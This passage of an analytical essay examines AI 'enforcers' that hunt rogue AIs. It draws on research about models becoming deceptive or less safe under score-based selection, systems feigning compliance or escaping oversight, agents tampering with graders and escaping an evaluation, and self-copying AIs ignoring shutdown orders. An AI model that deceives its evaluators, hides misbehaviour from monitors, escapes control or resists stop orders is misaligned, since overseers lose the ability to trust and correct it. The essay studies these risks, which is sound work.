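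This assumes that the company discovers every wrong shutdown. If reviewers discover only a fraction d of them, the penalty has to exceed 1.09/d. A penalty of 2 is then too small if reviewers discover fewer than about 54% of wrong shutdowns, and if they discover only 10%, the penalty has to be about 11. To set the penalty high enough, the company would need to know d, which depends on how many wrong shutdowns the reviewers missed.

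Penalties can also backfire when one variant's mistakes are harder to find, because they then select for mistakes that stay hidden. For example, the broad variant might mostly hit programs whose owners never complain, so that only one of its 60 mistakes is discovered, along with one of the careful variant's two. Each variant then loses p points, so no penalty can put the careful one ahead. A heavy penalty even makes the broad variant take over faster. With p at 50, the broad variant scores 105 and the careful one 42, and the ratio of broad to careful enforcers grows by a factor of 2.5 each round instead of 1.68.

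### Body counts in Vietnam and Colombia

The figures in that example are invented, but armies have done something similar. During the Vietnam War, American commanders used the number of enemy dead as their main measure of success. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) cites histories of the war in which senior officers set "production quotas" for their units and a high count was crucial for promotion. In one unit, soldiers with confirmed kills got three days' leave at the beach. Soldiers counted dead civilians as Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, and one recalled the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC".

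Colombia's case is better documented. Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, expanded the army and strengthened soldiers' incentives to fight left-wing guerrillas. Rewards for kills included money, leave, medals and promotion. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a secret army directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. It limited the number of payments for leaders but not for rank-and-file members. Soldiers did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and they could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards.

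Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives", a euphemism for murder, whereas an AI enforcer's false positive may be an honest mistake.

The official figures come from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal Colombia set up under its 2016 peace agreement. JEP (2021) counted at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. Dorado Suaza's (2026) *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* reports that the tribunal raised its figure to 7,837 in April 2026. The later figure covers 1990 to 2016, so the two are not directly comparable. The tribunal also cross-checked more sources, and Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives* notes that the increase does not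 necessarily mean investigators have uncovered new crimes.

A body count can differ greatly from what it is meant to measure. JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 combat kills that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast had reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful. Anyone who ranked those units by reported kills was therefore mostly ranking them by murders. The unlawful share was almost twice that in the invented example, where 39% of the broad enforcer's shutdowns are wrong.

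The tribunal passed its first sentence over the false positives in September 2025. According to Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 90*, the tribunal pointed to institutional incentives and operational pressures behind the killings. Incentives alone do not explain why the killings were much more common in some places than others, a question Acemoglu and colleagues studied.

In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a strong reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better with weak rewards or a flat wage. A school that pays teachers by test results, for example, may get less teaching of whatever the test omits.

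Acemoglu and colleagues give an officer two kinds of effort, one that produces dead guerrillas and one that produces dead civilians to pass off as guerrillas. In the simplest case, where neither kind of effort makes the other harder, the officer's choice is:

effort on false positives = πsα/c

Here s is the strength of the reward, π is how much the officer's career depends on it, c is how burdensome the effort is to the officer, and α, between 0 and 1, is how easily a false positive passes for a real success. α is high when courts are weak. If α is zero, officers put no effort into false positives, however large the reward. If α is above zero, a stronger reward produces more false positives, especially among ambitious officers. The model also implies that officers can gain from a higher α, which gives them a reason to weaken the courts.

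To test these predictions, they assembled yearly data on Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records that a Jesuit research organisation had compiled from the press, clergy and other local sources. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial staff. They measured career pressure by the share of brigades led by colonels. The army had nearly tripled in size and lacked generals, so colonels commanded brigades that generals would once have led, and their results could decide whether they were promoted to general.

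Between 2003 and 2008, false positives rose more where courts were weaker and where colonels commanded more of the brigades. Killings of real guerrillas did not rise in the same way where courts were weak, which suggests that the false positives were deliberate fraud rather than accidental deaths from harder fighting. In areas with more colonels, the courts also deteriorated during these years, and guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not discernibly fall. The differences between municipalities disappeared after 2008, when press coverage of the murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, led the government to end the incentives.

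Acemoglu and colleagues do not present these estimates as causal effects, because something else that changed over the period might explain them. But municipalities with different courts and commanders had been on similar trends before the incentives began, which makes such an explanation less likely.

The formula describes how one officer responds to a reward, but the Colombian army also chose which officers to keep and promote. A colonel who confessed to 57 false positives said that commanders forced out or transferred those who missed a quota of kills. A captain testified that another colonel had cared only about collecting enough "statistics" to become a general, which he later did. A general who took over the first colonel's brigade investigated its reports and dismissed him, and reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year without new soldiers being brought in.

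These soldiers knew that their victims were civilians and wanted the leave, the money or the promotion, whereas the broad enforcer spreads without any such knowledge or motive. The institutional problem is still much the same. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against paying for performance when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it. An enforcer that decides which programs are rogue and then shuts them down does both jobs. In Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, α would correspond to the share of the enforcer's wrong shutdowns that reviewers miss.

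### Experiments on AI models

Nobody has published a test of AI enforcers that compete to shut down the most rogue AIs, but researchers have rewarded other AI systems for narrow kinds of success and measured what else changed.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people, simulated by another AI model from written character descriptions, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

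Here are some of the results for that variant:

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

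After training, harm rose in nine of ten cases across five measures and two models, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the posts became more popular. In one example of harm, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience's preferences partly matched those of real people.

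Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and they followed one pass of training, so they do not show how large the harm would become over many rounds. El and Zou also selected among a model's answers, not among models, and trained that same model on the winning answers. For enforcers, the experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when a company trains one system on its most successful cases.

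Training on a bad score could also affect behaviour that the score doesn't measure. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples led models to behave harmfully or deceptively on other subjects. An enforcer that learned to exaggerate how many rogue AIs it shut down might become less honest in its other reports, though Betley and colleagues did not test enforcers.

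Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They call it "misevolution" when the improvement goes wrong in ways nobody intended. Despite the name, most of their experiments follow one agent as it changes, without competing variants.

In some of these experiments, each model trained itself on tasks it had created, and every model tested this way became less safe. When researchers repeated the process for two models and checked them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. As with subliminal learning, the decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing openly unsafe.

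In other experiments, the model stayed the same and only its stored notes changed. One simulated customer-service agent kept records of past cases and its customers' ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. An enforcer with a similar memory might start to drift in the same way after its owner praised a single doubtful shutdown.

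Shao and colleagues also ran one experiment that did select among variants. An automatic search revised a coding agent's procedure over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that solved the most programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning procedure looked harmless, since it only produced three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software. The search scored only programming success, so it did not penalise the loss of safety.

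This experiment is the most relevant to a company that keeps its best-scoring enforcer. However, it covered only one search on one model, and the agent had already failed to refuse nearly two-thirds of the harmful requests before the search began.

### A formal model of selection on a score

Researchers have to rely on theory to see what selection might do over many generations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which each AI system designs its own successors and people decide how much compute those successors get. This share of compute is the system's fitness, so its usefulness to people affects its spread only insofar as people give compute to useful systems.

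Fitness may not rise in this model, because a system may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that it rises towards the highest level any system can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which can only reproduce itself unchanged. The locked copies preserve each success, so one bad generation cannot undo it.

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, real capability and skill at deceiving the people who judge the systems. Under the same two conditions, the population ends up with as much of each as any system can reach. A system with both gets more compute than a system with either alone, so capability does not crowd out deception. For enforcers, the two parts would be correct shutdowns and wrong shutdowns that look correct to the judges. If the score rewards both, a company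 that keeps exact copies of its best-scoring enforcers as a precaution would help make maximum deception certain.

High average fitness does not rule out disaster either. Harris notes that if a single badly misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even when almost the whole population is close to maximum fitness.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. The systems in the model do not communicate, combine their code or adapt to what people do. Deception never makes a system less capable, and evaluators never learn to recognise it. If a company caught deceptive enforcers and scrapped them, deception would become a disadvantage and the result would no longer apply. The model therefore supports the claim that selection will increase deception only if deceptive systems remain more likely to be selected.

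### Whether a better score solves the problem

Developers could partly address this problem by choosing a better score than the number of shutdowns. In the worked example, a penalty of two points was enough, provided that reviewers found most of the mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite several studies from developing countries in which strong incentives for public servants generally worked, mostly where some other form of monitoring existed. The incentives backfired where monitoring was largely absent, as in a scheme for nurses in India.

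The quality of the checking therefore matters at least as much as the formula for the score. To improve it, the company could plant its own harmless programs and disabled rogue AIs among the enforcers' targets, and score the enforcers only on those. It would know the right answer for each one, so no mistake on a planted case could stay hidden. Harris favours objective tests of this kind because they remove the advantage of deceiving a human judge. He also warns that they do not end reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An enforcer that could recognise the planted cases might handle them correctly without changing how it treats its other targets.

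A company might also hope to correct an enforcer after its behaviour has deteriorated. Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs, and most of them recovered only part of the loss:

| What had changed | Repair | Safety measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, after self-training | Further safety training | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| A coding agent's memory | Instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals of harmful requests | 54.4% | 66.9% |
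| Working procedure | Instruction to consider safety when combining answers | Refusals of harmful requests | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The coding agent had refused 99.4% of such requests before it built up its memory. These repairs were first attempts, and better ones may exist, but they suggest that it is easier to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour than to remove it later.

Another remedy, suggested by Holmström and Milgrom's work, is to make the reward depend less on the score. Instead of allotting copies in proportion to shutdowns, the company could make the same number of copies of every enforcer that meets a standard, such as stopping at least 85 of 100 planted rogue AIs and no more than five harmless programs. The careful variant would probably pass and the broad one would fail, and an enforcer that had passed would gain nothing from extra shutdowns. But selection would no longer favour an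 enforcer that stopped 99 of the 100 over one that stopped 85, which an owner facing rapidly improving rogue AIs may find hard to accept.

A good score helps only if the company that owns the enforcer wants to use it. A wrong shutdown on the company's own servers interrupts its work, so it has a reason to count the mistake. When the target belongs to a stranger, the stranger bears the loss and the company may never hear of it. El and Zou make a similar point about markets, where deceptive advertising usually harms the public and not the advertiser, unless a court holds the advertiser liable. If customers choose among rival enforcers by the number of rogue AIs each claims to have stopped, a seller that adopts a stricter score will report a smaller number than its competitors.

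## Whether enforcers come to resemble the rogue AIs they hunt

Even an owner with a perfect score would have to keep changing its enforcers, because their targets change. Each new version has to catch the rogue AIs that got past the last one. Rogue AIs may hide, copy themselves and seize other people's machines, and an enforcer that hunts them might come to do the same.

### Arms races and the Red Queen

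*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, can change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey. The prey may then evolve a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps responding to the other, the result can be a runaway escalation, which Dawkins and Krebs call an arms race.

Leigh Van Valen proposed a related idea, the Red Queen effect, in 1973. He named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Running with the Red Queen* that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, but on average their fitness does not improve. It may even fall. In the formal model of *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric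 model*, conflict keeps both sides from reaching their best possible design, and both lose fitness while they go on changing. The equivalent for enforcers would be a fleet whose powers and budget grow every year while the share of rogue AIs it catches stays the same.

Arms races can also end. According to Dawkins and Krebs, one side may drive the other extinct, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the two may cycle indefinitely. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arms race between a bacterium and a virus that infects it escalated for a long time, until resistance did the bacterium more harm than good. Then new types kept replacing old ones on both sides, but neither side became stronger overall. Enforcers might likewise end up switching between specialised methods instead of adopting ever harsher ones.

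### Capability, methods and aims

The claim that enforcers will become like rogue AIs can mean that both sides gain capability, that both use the same methods, or that both end up with the same aims. An arms race directly predicts only the gain in capability.

An enforcer will come to share its target's methods only if those methods are also the best ones for stopping it. In nature, they often are not. Camellias have evolved thick fruit walls against weevils, and the weevils have evolved long snouts to bore through them, so their arms race has not made them more alike. Dawkins and Krebs think that symmetric arms races between species are unlikely to be important, because competitors tend to diverge. An enforcer and a rogue AI are more likely to resemble each other when they need the same thing and have only the same means of getting it, as when both spread by breaking into badly protected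 servers.

Enforcers that use rogue AIs' methods will come to share their aims only if using a method changes what an enforcer pursues. This is most plausible for self-copying. Suppose that a million copies of an enforcer are running when the owner orders them to stop, and that copying errors have made one in 10,000 ignore the order. The 100 copies that ignore it keep running, and if they double every day, there will be a million again in about two weeks. Another order to stop will then do nothing, though no copy had to want to survive. This invented example shows how an enforcer that copies itself leaves the "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction.

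The premise that enforcers come to resemble the rogue AIs they hunt is weaker for stealth. Human detectives lie to suspects without generally coming to share the suspects' aims. Still, an enforcer that learned to deceive rogue AIs might also learn to deceive its owner, since models trained to behave badly in one narrow area sometimes behave badly in others.

### How policing changes the policed

Policing selects among its targets, because it removes some of them more often than others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this for AI systems whose replication humans control. Humans try to identify the systems that put their own replication first, and cut the number of successors those systems leave by a fraction π, the penalty. They misjudge a fraction ε of systems. The model has four heritable types:

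- Self-directed systems put their own replication first.
- Compliant systems really do help humans, which costs them a fraction c of their successors.
- Display systems are self-directed but pay a cost, c_D, to look compliant.
- Escape systems pay a cost, c_E, to replicate outside the channels that humans control.

The type that leaves the most successors takes over. In Lo and Zhao's example, c and ε are both 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20. The growth factors below are relative to those of a self-directed system that humans leave alone:

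| Type | Growth factor | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

At a penalty of 0.1, self-direction still pays best. At 0.3, compliance does. At 0.9, display overtakes compliance, because humans sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, while display systems never pay the penalty. Compliance wins only if the penalty lies between two bounds:

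c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min{c_D, c_E} − c)/(ε(1 − c))

In the example, compliance wins when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The upper bound exists only because humans make mistakes, and the range narrows quickly as they make more. If they misjudged 20% of systems instead of 10%, the range would be about 0.16 to 0.28, and if they misjudged more than about 27%, no penalty would favour compliance. Making compliance harder to fake widens the range. If display carried a burden of 0.20, as escape does, compliance would win at any penalty above 0.123, even a total one.

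Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as evidence that penalties can lead to concealment. When developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it. Lo and Zhao also cite the 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents took part, and much of their activity involved understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

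An enforcer that shuts down every system it judges to be rogue in effect applies a penalty of 1, which favours display in Lo and Zhao's example. The systems left running would be the ones that look harmless, and the next enforcers would need deeper access to tell which of them are. This is one way harsh enforcement could drive an arms race.

The model describes the policed systems, so applying it to enforcers that humans evaluate and choose whether to copy is an inference. A compliant enforcer would stay within its mandate even when that meant catching fewer rogue AIs. A display enforcer would exceed its mandate where reviewers do not look, and an escape enforcer would run where its owner could not reach it.

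On this reading, copying a rogue AI's methods matters because it makes escape easier, which lowers c_E. An enforcer that can already install itself on unfamiliar machines has done much of the work of escaping. If c_E in the example fell from 0.20 to 0.12, the upper bound on the penalty would fall from 0.556 to 0.222. If it fell below about 0.11, no penalty would favour compliance. Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control selects for escape would then apply especially to enforcers.

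Lo and Zhao also ask what happens after control ends. If humans go on supporting all systems alike, good behaviour still handicaps a system but no longer brings any advantage, so the compliant systems' share of the population shrinks. With a 5% disadvantage per AI generation and 50 AI generations to each human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its earlier value within one human generation. A population with 99 aligned systems for every self-directed one would have a self-directed majority after about 90 AI generations.

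The decline can be hard to see at first. In simulations where human support still favoured some alignment, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher through the first human generation. It eventually fell close to long-run levels of between 0.20 and 0.48, but this typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations. An owner who checked a fleet of enforcers soon after relaxing control might therefore find little wrong.

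Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. The systems in their model do not coordinate, plan ahead or try to influence the people who judge them, but capable enforcers might do all three. The model also largely leaves out the companies that choose which systems to build, and those companies may matter more for enforcers than anything in the formulas.

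### The Welchia worm

The computer worm Welchia is an early example of a program that hunted another program by copying its methods. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone installing it. Dacey (2003) gives the sequence of events in *Information Security*, his testimony to Congress. Microsoft issued a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 16 July 2003. The Blaster worm, which exploited the flaw, appeared on 11 August and reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in 36 hours. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later.

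Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as Blaster. According to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, it then deleted Blaster if present, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* said Welchia would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

Welchia did great damage anyway, because it sent out so many test signals to find new machines that it choked the networks it was on. It disrupted Air Canada's systems, so travellers at Vancouver airport had to check in by hand. In Kentucky it interfered with state computers that handled food stamps and child support. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services on 50,000 US Navy computers nearly stopped. The Navy's antivirus software had protected it from Blaster, so it suffered more from Welchia, which was supposed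 to remove Blaster, than from Blaster itself. The Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped with Blaster but could not stem Welchia's traffic, according to Nextgov's *In need of a quick fix* (2003).

Most of this harm came from how Welchia spread and would have occurred whatever its author wanted. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the problem is general. In a 2003 essay quoted in *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier, 2005), he writes that good software distribution lets people choose what they install, stop or remove it, and know where it is. Each of these features makes a worm spread less well. Making a worm better at spreading therefore makes it harder to control, even if its payload is helpful.

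It is unclear whether Welchia's author meant well. In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) note that the worm also opened a backdoor on the computers it infected. They think it removed Blaster and patched the flaw to get rid of a competitor and avoid infecting the same machine twice. Attackers often close the hole they came in by so that nobody else can take the machine. Repairs alone therefore do not show whether a program is guarding a computer or keeping it for itself.

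Within a year, a second version of Welchia, Nachi-B, was circulating. According to DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, it could enter through two more flaws and also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom. A person presumably wrote these additions to its methods and targets, with no selection among variants and no AI involved. Welchia shows that an enforcer using a rogue program's methods can do the same kind of damage, but not that enforcers tend to acquire those methods.

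### An arms race in Core War

An experiment with language models gives more direct evidence on whether repeated conflict makes programs alike. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one simulated memory. Each warrior tries to be the last one running, for example by planting instructions that crash an opponent.

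A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and revised the warriors. In each round, a search tried many variants and kept the best one of each behavioural type. The overall winner became that round's champion, and the next round's warrior had to beat the earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, each starting from a different human-written warrior.

A warrior's generality was the share of 317 unfamiliar human-written warriors that it defeated or tied. In a separate test without successive rounds, one warrior was evolved against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together these specialists defeated or tied 96.3% of the opponents, but the average specialist defeated or tied only 27.9%. In the experiment with successive rounds, generality rose as the rounds continued, and one warrior defeated or tied about 85% of human-written opponents.

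Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human opponent, but their code did not. The convergence was weak. It appeared only in statistics across many runs, and the fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The most successful warriors tended to split into many parallel processes, because an opponent then had to stop every one of them. Conflict in this setting therefore rewarded a method similar to one that people fear in rogue AIs, which might protect themselves by running in many places.

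But every warrior in Core War has the same powers, and none can repair the simulated computer, ask its owner for help or switch it off. The rules also give every warrior the same aim from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether aims converge. It is a better guide to enforcers that compete with rogue AIs on equal terms than to enforcers with advantages of their own. Kumar and colleagues also note that in real security many attackers and defenders adapt at once, whereas old champions in their experiment never changed.

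The champions sometimes formed cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. There were 77% fewer such cycles when warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one. An owner of enforcers could likewise test each new version against old rogue AIs as well as recent ones, so that it does not lose the ability to stop the old ones.

### Advantages that rogue AIs lack

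One argument for letting enforcers copy themselves is that nothing else could keep up with a rogue AI that copies itself. Weaver and Ellis tested the equivalent claim about worms in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable computers. They released a "white" worm, meant to protect machines, after an equally fast malicious worm had infected 30 of them. In the median run, the white worm saved less than 3% of the machines, because when both worms grow at the same rate, a lead of 30 to 1 stays at about 30 to 1 until no uninfected machines are left. Even a white worm released at the same time as the malicious one would be expected to save only half.

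Weaver and Ellis proposed patch management instead. With the owner's consent, an administrator installs a small program on each computer to receive repairs. The administrator does not have to search for machines, and can keep connections open in advance and send the same repair to all of them at once. This can be faster than any worm, and the program cannot spread to machines whose owners never installed it. Weaver and Ellis add that an owner who could prepare a computer to help a white worm could install a patch management program on it instead.

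The events of 2003 give this some support. Dacey reported that many federal agencies had patched all their systems before they reported to the government's incident centre, and that the centre heard of very few Blaster infections. After Blaster and Welchia disrupted its network for two days, the Department of Veterans Affairs installed automated patching to protect 300,000 computers, according to Nextgov's *Plugging security holes* (2004). But consent and caution take time. The Navy was still testing the patch when Welchia struck, and one of its officers wished it had sent the patch out two days earlier.

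Enforcers could have other lasting advantages. A court can order a hosting company to hand over records or disconnect a customer. People can report suspicious programs, and chip owners can turn off their hardware. NVIDIA's Sentry can cut an agent off from its AI model, so Sentry does not have to be stealthier than the agent.

These advantages may matter more than ingenuity, because rogue AIs could be under stronger pressure to adapt. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit runs for its life but a fox only for its dinner, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Similarly, a rogue AI that loses an encounter may not survive, while an enforcer that loses one can try again. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such asymmetry to limit perpetual Red Queen contests. If the asymmetry holds for AIs, enforcers that rely only on outwitting their targets may fall behind.

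The advantages are weakest on machines whose owners do not cooperate. Rogue AIs would have reason to move to neglected servers, or to countries that refuse to help. Weaver and Ellis also concede that patch management cannot reliably clean a computer that an attacker already controls, because attackers often disable its defences. The enforcers' owners would then be tempted to let them break in. Breaking in is a serious crime in most countries whatever the intention, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a state might treat it as an act of war if its computers suffered enough damage. Enforcers could come to use the same methods as rogue AIs because their owners allowed it, without any drift in the enforcers' aims.

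### How to tell the outcomes apart

Researchers could test whether enforcers need to imitate their targets by running two groups of enforcers on a sealed network, against rogue AIs that adapt after every round. One group would use only authorised access, patches and control of the hardware. The other could also break into machines and copy itself. If the restricted group kept catching about as many rogue AIs as the other, those lasting advantages would be enough. If it fell further behind each round, enforcers would face real pressure to imitate their targets. The network would need a realistic share of machine owners who don't cooperate, since the result could depend heavily on them.

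Biologists can measure whether hosts and parasites are both gaining capability by exposing hosts from one time to parasites from another. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* describes these time-shift experiments. An enforcer from round 10 could likewise face rogue AIs from rounds 5, 10 and 15. If it beat the older ones easily and lost to the newer ones, both sides would be escalating. If its success rose and fell from one round of opponents to the next, the two sides might be cycling through strategies. The experiment would have to run for many rounds, because over a short period a cycle can look like steady escalation.

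To test whether the enforcers' aims had changed too, the researchers could remove every rogue AI from the network. An enforcer that had copied itself only to catch them should stop copying, give up the machines it holds and shut down when told to. If later versions did this less readily than earlier ones, they would have begun to pursue their own spread in practice. Outside the laboratory, the enforcers' owners could record what share of each version's captures involved entering a machine without permission from the machine's owner. A rising share would be a warning sign that the enforcers' methods were becoming more like those of their targets, even if the enforcers' owners had approved every step.

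## How preventing rogue AI leads to watching everyone

Even if its aims and methods never change, an enforcer that has to prevent every rogue AI disaster can never finish the job. The reasoning that leads from prevention to mass surveillance has four steps:

1. A single rogue AI that enforcers miss could cause a catastrophe.
2. Enforcers must therefore act early, on suspicion, before a rogue AI has done any harm.
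3. To act early, they must know about every place where an AI could run.
4. To know that, they must monitor all substantial compute, and perhaps also the people who could build or hide an AI.

Whether missing one rogue AI could be catastrophic depends on the AI. A hobbyist's chatbot that copies itself to a rented server is a nuisance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so missing one could be catastrophic by definition. Most rogue AIs would fall in between. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in 2026 broke into another company without causing a catastrophe, so a miss can leave time to recover. But an enforcer may not know which kind of AI it is facing.

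Early action matters most when a rogue AI copies itself, since an enforcer that waits will have more copies to find. The enforcer could act early without shutting the suspect down, by pausing it or slowing its network connection while someone investigates. A harmless program would then lose an hour's work instead of its data.

The less compute a dangerous AI requires, the more places enforcers need to know about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 16 high-end chips today would take fewer than two chips after two years and less than one after three. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. Monitoring data centres may be enough while dangerous AI still needs one, but after that enforcers would have to monitor home computers or the people who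 use them.

### When to act on a suspicion

An enforcer can shut down a harmless system, at a cost of C_FP, or miss a rogue AI, at a cost of C_FN. Suppose the probability that a suspect is rogue is p. Shutting it down has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it running has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Shutting it down is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the enforcer should act when the probability of a real threat is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and if it is a billion times as harmful, the threshold is about one in a billion. As the harm from a miss grows relative to a false alarm, the threshold falls towards zero.

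Rogue AIs would probably be rare, which makes a low threshold much more harmful. Suppose there are 10 million AI systems, of which 10 are rogue. An enforcer's test flags 99% of rogue AIs and only 0.1% of harmless systems. On average it flags 9.9 rogue AIs and about 10,000 harmless systems, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. Whether the enforcer should shut a system down then depends on what it knows about that system and how much worse a miss is:

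| System | Chance that it is rogue | Shut it down if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 false positives |
| Not yet tested | 1 in 1 million | 1 million false positives |
| Tested and not flagged | About 1 in 100 million | 100 million false positives |

If wrongly shutting down a system costs $1,000 and missing a rogue AI costs $1 trillion, the enforcer should shut down all 10 million systems, including those that passed the test. Shutting them all down would cost $10 billion, whereas the 0.1 rogue AIs that the test misses on average would cost $100 billion. The enforcer would therefore do the same thing whatever the test results were, even though the test is very accurate.

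An enforcer following this rule would probably ask for more surveillance before it shut everything down. Watching a system closely is better than shutting it down if the watching costs less than $1,000 and shows whether the system is rogue. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 10 rogue AIs and 10 harmless systems would still be flagged. Each further check needs more data about systems that are almost all harmless.

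### Counting the harm of acting

The rule treats each decision in isolation. An enforcer that scanned the 10 million systems every day would raise about 3.6 million false alarms a year. If its errors were independent from day to day, each harmless system would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm that year. If the errors were correlated across days, the same harmless systems would be flagged repeatedly.

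Shutting down many systems at once can also do more harm than shutting down the same number separately. One shop can survive without its ordering system for a day, but a city is in serious trouble if its hospitals, shops and banks all lose theirs. If shutting down all 10 million systems at once cost $200 billion instead of $10 billion, the enforcer should leave the systems that passed the test running.

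The largest correction comes from the possibility that enforcement itself causes a catastrophe. For example, a wrong shutdown might disable a country's early-warning system and help start a war. Suppose that each wrong shutdown does an ordinary harm h and also has a probability r of leading to a disaster as bad as a missed rogue AI. Then C_FP is h + r × C_FN. As C_FN grows, the threshold falls toward r/(1 + r) instead of zero. If r is one in a million, the threshold cannot go below about one in a million, and the enforcer should spare the systems that passed its test however bad a miss would be.

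Nobody knows the value of r or how much harm a missed rogue AI would do. An owner who includes only that harm in the calculation has in effect set r to zero. A defence can itself do grave harm, as when an immune system attacks the body's own tissue.

### Why prevention calls for resources

An enforcer would nearly always be better able to prevent rogue AI if it had more chips, wider access and more copies of itself. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential argument for it in 2008. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms, would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and could protect itself against damage by making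 copies of itself.

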